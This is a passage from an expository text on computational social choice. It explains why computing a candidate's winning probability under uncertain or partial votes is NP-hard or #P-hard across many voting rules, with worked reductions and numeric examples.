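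In the Copeland election, the certain votes decide every head-to-head contest except the one between *a* and *b*. If *a* or *b* wins that contest, the winner ties with *p* for the highest score, so *p* wins outright only if *a* and *b* draw.

With three candidates, Copeland and Maximin are easy to manipulate. If a coalition can succeed, it can do so with all its members casting the same ranking, so it is enough to try the six possible rankings. Plurality is easy to manipulate with any number of candidates, because the members can do no better than to vote for *p*.

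Walsh lists these numbers for deciding the possible winners of a weighted election. By the argument above, they also apply to the question of a candidate's chance of winning when every unknown vote is uniformly random. If voters can have other distributions, the evaluation problem becomes hard for more rules and with fewer candidates.

### Why easy manipulation does not imply easy evaluation

In approval voting, each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A coalition that wants *p* to win has an obvious best strategy, which is to approve only *p*. Conitzer and colleagues nevertheless proved that weighted evaluation is NP-hard for approval voting with three candidates.

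In their election, 2*K* + 1 votes are certain to approve only *p*. For each number *k*ᵢ, there is also a voter of weight 2*k*ᵢ who approves only *a* or only *b*, with probability 1/2 each. These voters have a total weight of 4*K*. If *a* and *b* get 2*K* each, *p* wins by one vote. Any other split gives one of them at least 2*K* + 2, and *p* loses. With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, *p* has seven votes and the random voters have weights 2, 4 and 6. Two of the eight scenarios divide the weight equally, so *p* wins with probability 1/4.

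Manipulation is easy because the members of a coalition can all approve *p*. A probability distribution can exclude those ballots, as it does here, where the random voters never approve *p*.

Every ballot in this election names exactly one candidate, so the election is also a plurality election. The proof therefore also shows that evaluation is NP-hard for plurality with three candidates and weighted voters.

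The problem is hard even with two candidates if the threshold *r* is 1/2 instead of 0. For each number *k*ᵢ, we create a voter of weight 2*k*ᵢ who tosses a fair coin to choose between *a* and *b*. We then add one voter of weight 1 who always chooses *a*. The coin-tossing voters have a total weight of 4*K*, so *a* wins if it gets at least 2*K* from them. By symmetry, *a* is as likely to get more than 2*K* as less, so its probability of winning is 1/2 plus half the probability that it gets exactly 2*K*. This is greater than 1/2 exactly when the numbers can be split equally. The chance question is easy with two candidates, because we only have to give *a* every vote it might receive and check whether it wins.

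### The cup rule

The cup rule is a knockout tournament in which a majority vote decides each match. If the schedule is known, a coalition can find out in polynomial time whether it can make *p* win, with any number of candidates. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, showed that the problem becomes NP-hard with three candidates if part of each member's ranking is fixed.

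In Walsh's tournament, A plays B and the winner plays C. For numbers that add up to 2*K*, the certain votes are:

- weight 1 for C > B > A
- weight 2*K* − 1 for C > A > B
- weight 2*K* − 1 for B > C > A

For each number *k*ᵢ there is also a voter of weight 2*k*ᵢ who prefers A to C but may place B anywhere. With these voters' support, A beats C by one vote, so C can win the tournament only if B beats A and then loses to C.

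In the certain votes, B leads A by one vote and C leads B by one vote. To keep both leads, at least half of the open weight must rank B above A, and at least half must rank C above B. None of these voters can do both, because that would put C above A, and they all prefer A to C. So exactly half the weight must rank B above A and the other half must rank C above B, which is possible only if the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

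Suppose each open voter is equally likely to rank the candidates A > C > B, A > B > C or B > A > C. Then C has a positive probability of winning exactly when an equal split exists. Walsh concludes that evaluation is NP-hard for the cup rule with three or more candidates. He uses a similar construction to show that Copeland is hard with three candidates instead of four, provided C can win a three-way tie.

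Walsh warns against applying the result too readily to sporting competitions such as the World Cup. The proof requires each voter's preferences to be transitive, so that a voter who ranks C above B and B above A also ranks C above A. Without that restriction, predicting the winner may be easy.

### Equal weights and correlated votes

Most elections give every voter the same weight. To extend the hardness results to these elections, Conitzer and Sandholm replace each voter of weight *k* with *k* voters of weight 1 whose votes are perfectly correlated. One random draw decides the ranking for the whole group, with the same probabilities as for the original voter. Every candidate then has the same probability of winning as in the weighted election, so the problem is just as hard.

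The argument depends on how the input describes the groups. A group of a million voters can appear as one distribution and the number 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits, or as a list of a million separate voters. Conitzer and colleagues point out that their proof works only for the compact description. A Partition problem with 50 numbers of 50 binary digits each takes up 2,500 digits, but the groups in the election would have around 10¹⁵ members. Listing them would take exponential time, so the reduction would no longer be fast.

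Partition itself is easy when the numbers are small. A computer can go through them one at a time and keep a list of all the sums it can make so far, which never has more than 2*K* + 1 entries. For 100 numbers no larger than 1,000, this takes at most about ten million steps. The problem is hard only when the numbers are huge compared with the number of digits needed to write them all.

In reply to Conitzer and Sandholm, Hazon and colleagues made this point to explain why their own voter-by-voter table still works for a fixed number of candidates when the weights are moderate. They add that perfect correlation only simulates weights, and that Walsh's results also depend on perfect correlation. If the groups of perfectly correlated voters are independent of one another, the algorithm can add each group in one step, as a single voter with a large weight.

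The size of the weights therefore determines whether these hardness results matter in practice. If party groups in a parliament of 600 members vote as blocks, there are at most 180,901 ways to divide the votes among three candidates. A company with a billion shares has about 5 × 10¹⁷ ways to divide them, but only a small fraction of these can occur if it has few shareholders.

### What this means for a strategic voter

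Conitzer and colleagues also used the hardness of evaluation to show that manipulation by a single voter is hard when the other votes are uncertain. With weighted voters, they add a manipulator of weight 0 to a hard evaluation problem. The manipulator cannot change the result, so deciding whether some ballot gives *p* a probability of winning above *r* is the same as deciding whether *p*'s probability is already above *r*.

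If all voters must have equal weight, the manipulator's single vote might change the outcome. Making the groups large enough prevents this. The groups in the Borda election above are already large enough, because *p* leads or trails the best rival by at least three points in every scenario, and one ballot can change the difference between two candidates by at most two. Conitzer and colleagues prove hardness for a single equal-weight voter under all six rules in the table above, with the same numbers of candidates.

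Manipulation can count as hard even when the manipulator's ballot makes no difference, because the problem is to tell whether any ballot gives *p* a probability above *r*. Conitzer and colleagues sketch, without fully proving, why choosing the best ballot would generally be hard too. Suppose a voter values a victory for *p* at 1, a victory for *a* at *r*, and any other result at 0. Some ballots guarantee that *a* wins, while the others rule *a* out and leave *p* with an uncertain chance. This can happen under STV if a sincere vote saves a third candidate from elimination in the first round, and later transfers then elect *a*. The voter should give up the certain victory for *a* only if *p*'s probability of winning exceeds *r*, so choosing the better ballot requires solving the evaluation problem.

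Even so, the protection is weak. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that many elections may still be easy to manipulate. A strategic voter also doesn't need exact probabilities. In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) describe a coalition that draws random profiles from its beliefs about the other voters, then uses an optimisation program to find the ballots that succeed in the most samples. With enough samples, this comes close to maximising the probability of success. In their experiments, this manipulation usually did little harm to social welfare, measured by the winner's score under the voting rule.

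Recent work also looks for ways to choose a ballot without the exact probability. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* uses upper and lower limits on a voter's expected gain. One of its examples is a plurality election with three voters, in which ties go to *a* first, then *b*, then *c*. Voter 3 votes for *c*. Voter 1 is certain to vote for *a* with probability 1/2, and otherwise votes for *a* or *b* with unknown odds. Voter 2 prefers *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and is considering a switch from *b* to *c*:

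- If voter 1 votes for *a*, the switch makes *c* win instead of *a*, a gain of 1.
- If voter 1 votes for *b*, the switch makes *c* win instead of *b*, a loss of 1.

The first case has a probability of at least 1/2, so the expected gain lies between 0 and 1. Voter 2 can therefore switch without expecting to lose, even though the exact probabilities are unknown. It remains an open question whether bounds tight enough to be useful can be computed quickly when the exact expectation is intractable.

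Other approaches use no probabilities. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026), a coalition knows nothing about the other votes and judges its options by the range of results each could produce. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) consider a voter who can bring like-minded people to the polls instead of voting insincerely. They calculate how many extra copies of the voter's sincere ballot guarantee a result at least as good as the best manipulation. With 101 voters and four candidates, the number is two under Borda, 50 under plurality and 100 under STV.

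## Why is it hard even under plurality when there are many candidates?

Hazon and colleagues proved that the evaluation problem is #P-hard under plurality in the explicit model when the number of candidates can grow with the number of voters, even if the voters are independent and have one vote each. Their proof turns a graph into an election in which one candidate's probability of winning gives the number of perfect matchings in the graph. With three or four candidates, the problem is hard only if the weights are enormous or the votes are perfectly correlated.

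### The proof for plurality

A bipartite graph has two groups of points, here *x*₁, …, *x*ᵣ and *y*₁, …, *y*ᵣ, and every link joins an *x* to a *y*. A perfect matching pairs each *x* with a different *y* that it is linked to, as with the workers and jobs earlier. Counting these matchings is #P-hard.

Hazon and colleagues build an election with *r* + 2 candidates and *r* + 2 voters from the graph. The candidates are *y*₁, …, *y*ᵣ and two extra ones, *y*₀ and *a*. The voters behave as follows:

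- Each *x*ᵢ votes for each of its neighbours in the graph with probability 1/*r*. If *x*ᵢ has *d* neighbours, this leaves a probability of 1 − *d*/*r*, with which *x*ᵢ votes for *y*₀.
- An extra voter *x*₀ is certain to vote for *y*₀.
- An extra voter *w* is certain to vote for *a*.

Ties go to *a*. Since *a* gets exactly one vote in every scenario, *a* wins exactly when no other candidate gets more than one.

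If the random votes form a perfect matching, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵣ get one vote each from the random voters, *y*₀ gets one from *x*₀, and *a* wins the tie. If they do not, either two random voters chose the same *y*, or one of them chose *y*₀, who already had a vote from *x*₀. In both cases some candidate has at least two votes and *a* loses.

Each perfect matching therefore corresponds to exactly one scenario in which *a* wins. That scenario requires *r* independent choices, each with probability 1/*r*, so it has probability *r*^(−*r*). Adding up the scenarios gives

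Pr[*a* wins] = *r*^(−*r*) × the number of perfect matchings.

Multiplying the probability by *r*^*r* gives the number of perfect matchings. Writing down the election is quick because the graph has at most *r*² links. A fast method for evaluating plurality elections would therefore also be a fast way to count perfect matchings, which proves that the evaluation problem is #P-hard.

### An example with two perfect matchings

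Take *r* = 3, and let *x*₁ have the neighbours *y*₁ and *y*₂, let *x*₂ have all three *y*'s, and let *x*₃ have only *y*₃. The voters then have these probabilities:

| Voter | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | *y*₃ | *y*₀ | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₃ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| *x*₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *w* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a perfect matching, *x*₃ must be matched with *y*₃, which leaves *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the other two voters in either order. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 scenarios, and *a* wins only in the two that correspond to these matchings. Each of those two has probability 1/27, so *a* wins with probability 2/27, or about 0.074.

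If a random draw breaks ties, *a* has a one in five chance of winning a five-way tie, so its overall probability of winning falls to 2/135. In general, random tie-breaking multiplies the formula by 1/(*r* + 2), which makes the problem no easier. Under the unique-winner convention, *a* could never win this election, but giving *a* a second certain vote fixes the proof, because *a* then wins outright exactly when every other candidate has at most one vote.

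The problem is also hard when vote totals are large, because adding 1,000 certain votes for every candidate would not change the winner in any scenario. The hardness depends on uncertainty about which candidate each voter will choose. If the only doubt is who will turn out, plurality stays easy.

The random voters can also have arbitrary probabilities. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that *x*ᵢ votes for *y*ⱼ, with any remaining probability going to *y*₀. Each one-to-one assignment of *y*₁, …, *y*ᵣ to the *x*'s has a probability equal to the product of its *r* values of *p*ᵢⱼ. The sum of these products is the probability that *a* wins, and it is by definition the permanent of the table of *p*ᵢⱼ. For example, suppose there are two random voters. The first votes for *y*₁ with probability 0.5 and *y*₂ with probability 0.3, and the second does so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. Then *a* wins with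 probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36.

### k-approval and veto

For *k*-approval, Hazon and colleagues add *k* − 1 dummy candidates for each candidate in the plurality election. A voter who would have voted for *y*₂ now approves *y*₂ and its dummies, and likewise for the other candidates. Each dummy always has the same score as its original candidate, so *a* still wins exactly when the random votes form a perfect matching. The proof works for every fixed *k* and uses *k*(*r* + 2) candidates.

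It does not cover veto or *k*-veto, where the number of approved candidates grows with the total number of candidates. Baumeister and Hogrebe covered these rules by proving #P-hardness in the explicit model for every positional scoring rule whose points are easy to compute.

The plurality election needs only a small change to work for veto. Each voter ranks last the candidate they would have voted for, and the candidate with the fewest last places wins, with ties going to *a*. Candidate *a* has one last place and wins only if each of *y*₁, …, *y*ᵣ has at least one. There are only *r* random voters, so each must pick a different *y*, as in a perfect matching.

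### Borda and Copeland

A Borda ballot gives points to nearly every candidate, so votes meant to help one candidate also affect the others. Hazon and colleagues remove these side effects by cancelling each ranking with its reverse. Two voters with opposite rankings together give every candidate the same number of Borda points, and their votes make every head-to-head contest a draw.

The candidates are *c*₀, …, *c*ᵣ and *a*. Arrange the *c*'s in a circle, and let *s*ᵢ be the ranking that starts at *c*ᵢ, goes once round the circle and puts *a* last. For *r* = 3 the four rankings are:

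- *s*₀: *c*₀ > *c*₁ > *c*₂ > *c*₃ > *a*
- *s*₁: *c*₁ > *c*₂ > *c*₃ > *c*₀ > *a*
- *s*₂: *c*₂ > *c*₃ > *c*₀ > *c*₁ > *a*
- *s*₃: *c*₃ > *c*₀ > *c*₁ > *c*₂ > *a*

The random voters choose among these rankings as they chose among candidates before. Voter *x*ⱼ casts *s*ᵢ with probability 1/*r* for each *y*ᵢ that the graph links to *x*ⱼ, and casts *s*₀ with the remaining probability. Voter *x*₀ always casts *s*₀. Another *r* + 1 voters always cast the reverses of *s*₀, …, *s*ᵣ, one each.

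If the random votes form a perfect matching, each ranking occurs once, along with its reverse, so all candidates tie and *a* wins the tie. Otherwise, some ranking *s*ᵢ is missing. In every other *s* ranking, *c*ᵢ comes directly after its neighbour in the circle, *c*ᵢ₋₁, so *c*ᵢ₋₁ gets more points than *c*ᵢ from these votes. The reversed rankings give all the *c*'s equal points, so the final scores cannot all be equal. Since *a* is last in half the votes and first in the other half, it always gets exactly the average score. Some other candidate must therefore score above the average, and *a* loses.

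The same election works for Copeland. When *s*ᵢ is missing, *c*ᵢ₋₁ beats *c*ᵢ head to head and does at least as well as *c*ᵢ against everyone else, so the Copeland scores are not all equal. Since they always add up to zero, some candidate has a positive score, while *a* draws every contest and scores zero.

Here are the scores in the example with *r* = 3, first for a perfect matching and then for a scenario in which both *x*₁ and *x*₂ choose *s*₁:

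| Rankings cast by *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | Rule | *c*₀ | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | *c*₃ | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ | Borda | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ | Copeland | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₃ | Borda | 15 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₃ | Copeland | −1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The graph is the same as before, so *a* again wins with probability 2/27 under both rules.

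### Bucklin

Under the Bucklin rule, each voter approves their top *k* candidates in round *k*. The count stops in the first round in which more than half the voters approve some candidate, and the candidate with the most approvals in that round wins. In the nine-voter election used earlier to compare the rules, no candidate has five first places. In round 2, C has nine approvals, B has five and A has four, so C wins.

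Hazon and colleagues again use 2(*r* + 1) voters, so a majority is *r* + 2 approvals. The first half consists of *x*₀ and the random voters. Their ballots put one of *c*₀, …, *c*ᵣ first, then *r* dummy candidates, then *a*. The other *r* + 1 voters are certain to put *a* first, followed by *r* of the *c*'s. Each of these ballots leaves out a different *c*, so every *c* gets exactly *r* approvals from this half by round *r* + 1.

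If the random votes form a perfect matching, every *c* also has one first place. In round *r* + 1, *a* and each *c* have *r* + 1 approvals, one short of a majority. In the next round all 2(*r* + 1) voters approve *a*, who wins. If the random votes do not form a perfect matching, some *c* has at least two first places and reaches a majority by round *r* + 1, when *a* is still one approval short. For *r* = 3 there are eight voters, and *a* either wins in round 5 with eight approvals or loses by round 4 to a *c* with at least five. This proof doesn't depend on how ties are broken, because *a* is never in one.

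### STV and Maximin

Neither Hazon and colleagues nor Baumeister and Hogrebe treat STV with equal weights and an unlimited number of candidates, but an election of the same kind shows that it is also #P-hard. The candidates are *y*₁, …, *y*ᵣ, *z* and *a*, with *r* at least 2. The certain votes are:

- *r* votes for each *y*ⱼ, with *z* second and *a* third
- *r* + 1 votes for *z*, with *a* second
- *r* + 2 votes for *a*, with *z* second

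Each random voter *x*ᵢ ranks *y*ⱼ first, *z* second and *a* third with probability 1/*r* for each neighbour *y*ⱼ. Otherwise, *x*ᵢ ranks *z* first and *a* second. If *z* ties for the fewest votes, *z* drops out.

In a perfect matching, every *y* has *r* + 1 votes, the same as *z*. *z* loses the tie and drops out first, and its votes pass to *a*. The *y*'s drop out next and, with *z* gone, their votes also pass to *a*, who wins. Otherwise, at least one *y* gets no random vote and drops out before *z*. Its *r* votes take *z* to at least 2*r* + 1, more than any other candidate has, and *z* gains again whenever another candidate drops out. So *a* wins exactly when the random votes form a perfect matching, and its probability of winning is the same as under plurality.

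For *r* = 3 there are 21 voters. In a perfect matching, the three *y*'s and *z* have four votes each and *a* has five. After *z* drops out, *a* has nine votes, and when the first *y* drops out, *a* has a majority with 13. If two random voters choose *y*₁ and one chooses *y*₃, then *y*₂ has three votes and drops out, and *z* rises from four votes to seven. When *y*₃ drops out, *z* has a majority with 11.

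The cyclic construction used for Borda and Copeland does not work for Maximin. In that election, *a* draws with every other candidate, so nobody's worst result can be better than a draw, and *a* always shares first place. Hazon and colleagues left the complexity of exact evaluation open for Maximin with equal weights, but they showed that the chance question is NP-complete, so exact evaluation is at least NP-hard.

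### When the head-to-head results are random

Copeland uses only the results of head-to-head contests, so we can assign probabilities to those results directly, without modeling voters. Saarinen, Goldsmith and Tovey studied this model in *Probabilistic Copeland Tournaments* (2015), where every pair of candidates meets once and the results are independent. It fits a round-robin sports league in which the team with the most wins comes first. But in an election with uncertain voters, the results are correlated because one voter's ranking affects many contests at once.

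The problem remains hard even under independence. Saarinen and colleagues proved that computing a team's probability of finishing first, alone or tied, is #P-complete even if every game's outcome is either certain or a fair coin toss. They reduce from the #P-complete problem of counting Eulerian orientations of a graph in which every point has an even number of links. An Eulerian orientation gives each link a direction so that every point has as many links pointing in as out.

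Take such a graph with *n* points. Each point becomes a team, and each link becomes a game decided by a coin toss, with the arrow pointing from the winner to the loser. Saarinen and colleagues add a team *z* and 4*n* + 1 filler teams, and fix all the other results so that:

- *z* wins exactly 4*n* games
- each team from the graph ends with 4*n* wins if it wins exactly half of its random games
- no filler team can win enough games to come first

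If some team from the graph wins fewer than half of its random games, another must win more than half, and that team finishes ahead of *z*. So *z* comes first exactly when every team wins half of its random games. With *f* random games,

Pr[*z* comes first] = the number of Eulerian orientations / 2^*f*.

The smallest example is a triangle, where three teams each play the other two. There are 17 teams in total, and *z* wins 12 games. The random games have eight possible outcomes. In two of them, one for each direction round the triangle, each of the three teams wins one game and loses one. So *z* comes first with probability 1/4.

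Saarinen and colleagues also consider someone who can fix the results of some games. Deciding whether fixing them can raise a team's probability of winning above a given number is #P-hard too, since the problem is already #P-hard when no games can be fixed.

### What #P-hardness implies

By Toda's theorem, a fast method for any of these evaluation problems would give fast methods for every problem in NP and for problems that seem harder, such as deciding whether the first player in a two-move game has a move that succeeds against every reply. #P-hardness is therefore stronger evidence against a fast method than NP-hardness. This evidence is still conditional, because nobody has proved that #P problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

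Asking only whether the probability exceeds a threshold is not much easier than computing it, because one can find the exact number by bisection. When *r* = 3, *a*'s probability is a whole number of 27ths, from 0 to 6, because there are at most 3! = 6 perfect matchings. Three questions are therefore enough to find it. In the example above, the probability is not greater than 3/27, is greater than 1/27, and is not greater than 2/27, so it must be 2/27. For *r* = 20 there are 20! + 1 possible values, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but 62 questions suffice. Saarinen and colleagues use the same kind of search in their proof about fixing games. Only some thresholds are hard, though. Whether *a*'s probability is greater than 0 depends on whether the graph has any perfect matching, which a fast method can decide.

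#P-hardness does not say how slow the best method has to be. Dell, Marx and colleagues (2012), in *Exponential Time Complexity of the Permanent and the Tutte Polynomial*, point out that some #P-hard problems have algorithms much faster than others, although all the known ones take more than polynomial time. For the permanent, a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963 needs about *r* × 2^*r* operations instead of going through all *r*! possible matchings.

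In the plurality election, Ryser's formula gives the probability that every *y* gets a vote. For any set *S* of the *y*'s, the probability that all the random votes go to candidates in *S* is easy to compute, because it is the product of each voter's probability of voting for a candidate in *S*. The formula starts with this probability for the set of all the *y*'s, subtracts the probabilities for the sets with one *y* missing, adds those for the sets with two missing, and so on. In the example, the full set gives 2/3 × 1 × 1/3 = 6/27, the sets {*y*₁, *y*₃} and {*y*₂, *y*₃} give 2/27 each, and all the others give 0, so the probability is 6/27 − 2/27 − 2/27 = 2/27.

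With *r* = 30, the formula takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, which is feasible on an ordinary computer, while 30! is about 2.7 × 10³². With *r* = 100, it takes more than 10³² operations, so it is still impractical for large *r*. It also doesn't apply to plurality elections in general, where candidates can win with many different totals.

Two results from late 2026 affect what we can conclude from the reduction. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the permanent therefore has no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size, meaning that it can't be computed with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Since *a*'s winning probability is the permanent of the table of *p*ᵢⱼ, no such circuit can evaluate plurality elections with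 an unlimited number of candidates. Even without assuming P ≠ NP, this rules out a polynomial version of the voter-by-voter algorithm that only adds and multiplies probabilities. A fast program could still exist, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. The other result, from October, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithm also counts solutions, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Dell and colleagues had relied on variants of the hypothesis to argue that computing the permanent takes time exponential in *r*, and the reduction extended that bound to plurality. The bound may still be true, but that argument no longer supports it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that many bounds of this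 type survive in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis that remains plausible. The #P-hardness proofs still hold because they never used the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The elections in these proofs are also extreme in that *a* almost never wins. A graph with *r* = 20 has at most 20! perfect matchings, so *a*'s probability of winning is at most 20!/20²⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. A guess of 0 would be almost exactly right, so the hardness of computing the exact probability doesn't settle how well it can be approximated.

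## Which rules stay easy when the only doubt is who will vote?

In the uncertain-turnout model, each voter *i* has a known ranking and votes with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others. Imber and Kimelfeld proved that a candidate's probability of winning is then easy to compute under plurality and veto, with any number of candidates, but #P-hard under most other common rules. A campaign that has canvassed a district is in roughly this position, because it has a good idea of who supports whom but not of who will vote.

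### The algorithm for plurality

Under plurality, a voter with a known ranking can add a vote to only one candidate. Each candidate therefore has a separate group of supporters, and since the voters act independently, the candidates' scores are independent too. If *c* gets *s* votes, *c* wins or ties when every rival gets at most *s*. So

The probability that *c* wins is the sum, over *s* from 0 to *n*, of Pr[*c* gets *s* votes] × the product, over all rivals *d*, of Pr[*d* gets at most *s* votes].

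To find the distribution of one candidate's score, we add the supporters one at a time. Let *N*(*t*, *y*) be the probability that exactly *y* of the first *t* supporters vote. Then

*N*(*t*, *y*) = *p*ₜ × *N*(*t*−1, *y*−1) + (1 − *p*ₜ) × *N*(*t*−1, *y*).

Suppose A has two supporters, who vote with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. B has three supporters and C has one, and these four people each vote with probability 0.5. A gets no votes with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, one vote with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and two votes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

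| Votes *s* | Pr[A gets *s*] | Pr[B gets *s*] | Pr[C gets *s*] | Contribution to A's chance of winning or tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.02 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.00125 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.72 × 0.875 × 1 = 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

A wins or ties with probability 0.761, and B with probability 0.606. B would win if everybody voted, but A's supporters are more likely to vote. To count only outright wins, we require every rival to get at most *s* − 1 votes, which gives 0.376 for A and 0.234 for B.

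Finding all the score distributions for 10,000 voters takes at most about 50 million updates, however many candidates there are. A separate list for each candidate is enough here, whereas the general table for the explicit model needs an entry for every combination of scores.

Veto works almost the same way, because the candidate with the fewest last places wins whatever the turnout. The formula becomes the sum, over *b*, of Pr[*c* has *b* last places] times the product of Pr[*d* has at least *b* last places] over all rivals *d*. If each of the six voters above ranked their first choice last instead, A would win or tie with probability 0.02 + 0.26 × 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.134.

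### Why plurality is hard in the explicit model but easy here

In the explicit model, a voter may be undecided between two candidates. If one gets the vote, the other does not, so their scores are no longer independent and we cannot multiply the probabilities. In the earlier plurality election with two perfect matchings, *a* wins if *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ each get at most one vote from the random voters and *y*₀ gets none. These events have probabilities 8/9, 8/9, 8/9 and 2/9. Their product is 0.156, more than twice *a*'s true probability of winning, which is 2/27, or 0.074.

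The hardness proof used each random voter to represent a vertex in a graph, with a choice among several edges. A voter whose only choice is whether to vote can represent a single edge, which is either present or absent. But the ballot then has to give points to two candidates, one for each end of the edge, and a plurality ballot gives a point to only one. A 2-approval ballot gives points to two, and the problem becomes hard again under that rule.

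### How the other rules become hard

Imber and Kimelfeld's hardness proofs use some voters who are certain to vote and *k* optional voters who each vote with probability 1/2. The probability that *c* wins is again a count divided by 2^*k*, where the count is now the number of sets of optional voters whose participation makes *c* win.

| Rule | What the winning sets correspond to |
|---|---|
| *k*-approval, *k* ≥ 2 | Matchings: sets of links that share no points |
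| *k*-veto, *k* ≥ 2 | Edge covers: sets of links that touch every point |
| Borda | Matchings |
| Condorcet, Maximin | Exact covers: sets of triples that contain every item exactly once |

For 2-approval, the candidates are the points of a graph and two others, *c* and *d*. One voter is certain to vote and approves *c* and *d*. For each link, an optional voter approves the two points that the link joins. Since *c* always has one vote, *c* wins or ties exactly when no point has more than one, that is, when the links of the participating voters form a matching, which may be empty and need not cover every point. For larger *k*, each ballot also approves *k* − 2 dummy candidates who appear on no other ballot.

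Four points in a row, joined by three links, have five matchings: the empty set, each of the three single links, and the two outer links together. So *c* wins or ties in five of the eight scenarios, with probability 5/8.

For 2-veto, the certain voter ranks *c* and *d* in the last two places, and each optional voter ranks the two ends of a link there. Candidate *c* then has one veto, so it wins or ties only if every point has at least one veto. With the same four points, both outer links must be present and the middle link may be present or absent, so the probability is 2/8.

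A Borda ballot also gives scores to candidates below the top, so the proof has to make those scores negligible. Imber and Kimelfeld add about *n*³ filler candidates for a graph with *n* points. Each optional ballot ranks the two ends of its link first, then the fillers, then the other points, and *c* last. The example of four points in a row has 66 candidates. On each optional ballot, the ends of the link score 65 and 64, the other two points score 2 and 1, and *c* scores 0. The certain votes give *c* a lead of 127 over each point. A point that belongs to one participating link gains at most 69, but a point that belongs to two gains at least 128 and overtakes *c*. So *c* wins or ties exactly when the participating links form a matching.

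For the Condorcet rule, there are 3*q* items, with *q* at least 3, and a list of triples of items. The candidates are the items, *c* and *d*. The voters are:

- *q* − 1 voters who are certain to rank the items first, then *c*, then *d*
- two voters who are certain to rank *c* first, then *d*, then the items
- for each triple, one optional voter who ranks its three items first, then *d*, then *c*, then the other items

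The certain votes put *c* ahead of *d* by *q* + 1 to 0, and every optional voter prefers *d*. So *c* beats *d* only if at most *q* of them vote. With at most *q* voting, *c* loses to or ties with any item that appears in two participating triples. *c* beats an item that appears in one participating triple only if all *q* vote, and the score is then *q* + 1 to *q*. The participating triples must therefore contain each of the 3*q* items exactly once.

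For example, if nine items are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid and the triples are its three rows and three columns, the only exact covers are the set of all rows and the set of all columns. So *c* is the Condorcet winner in two of the 64 scenarios.

The Maximin proof also limits the number of participating triples to *q*. A candidate *w* gains a point from every optional voter and overtakes *c* if more than *q* of them vote. Another candidate has a fixed score of 2*q*, which *c* reaches only if every item appears in at least one participating triple. As before, at most *q* triples can include all 3*q* items only if they form an exact cover.

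All these proofs need an unlimited number of candidates. If the number is fixed, the voter-by-voter table still works, because a voter who stays at home leaves the totals unchanged. The hardness results also apply only to exact probabilities. For *k*-approval and *k*-veto, we can quickly tell whether *c* has any chance of winning, and for all the scoring rules in the table, we can quickly approximate the probability that *c* loses.

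### Rules that give two, one or no points

Imber and Kimelfeld also studied rules that give two points to the top *f* candidates, none to the bottom *l*, and one to everyone in between. To prove hardness when *f* is at least 2, they start with *f*-approval, where the problem is already hard, and add *l* dummy candidates at the bottom of every ballot. Each original candidate then gets one more point per ballot than under *f*-approval, so the winner is the same. When *l* is at least 2, they start with *l*-veto and put *f* dummies at the top of every ballot. They then add enough voters who are certain to vote against the dummies to keep the dummies from winning.

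This leaves the rule (2, 1, …, 1, 0), which Imber and Kimelfeld listed as open in 2021. A short construction shows that it is #P-hard as well. Subtracting one point per ballot from every candidate doesn't change the winner, so we can score a first place as +1, a last place as −1 and everything else as 0. Take a bipartite graph with points *x*₁, …, *x*ᵣ and *y*₁, …, *y*ᵣ, and let the candidates be these points and *c*. The voters are:

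- for each *i*, one voter who is certain to rank *x*ᵢ first and *y*ᵢ last
- for each link between an *x* and a *y*, one optional voter who ranks that *y* first and that *x* last

Since *c* is never first or last, its score is always 0. The certain votes give each *x* a score of +1 and each *y* a score of −1. For *c* to win or tie, each *x* must get at least one last place from the optional voters, and each *y* can get at most one first place. Every optional ballot has one of each, so exactly *r* of these voters must take part and their links must form a perfect matching. Therefore

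Pr[*c* wins or ties] = the number of perfect matchings / 2^(number of links).

The graph from the earlier plurality example has six links and two perfect matchings, so the probability is 2/64. To make *c* win outright in the same scenarios, we can add a candidate *d* and one certain vote with *c* first and *d* last.

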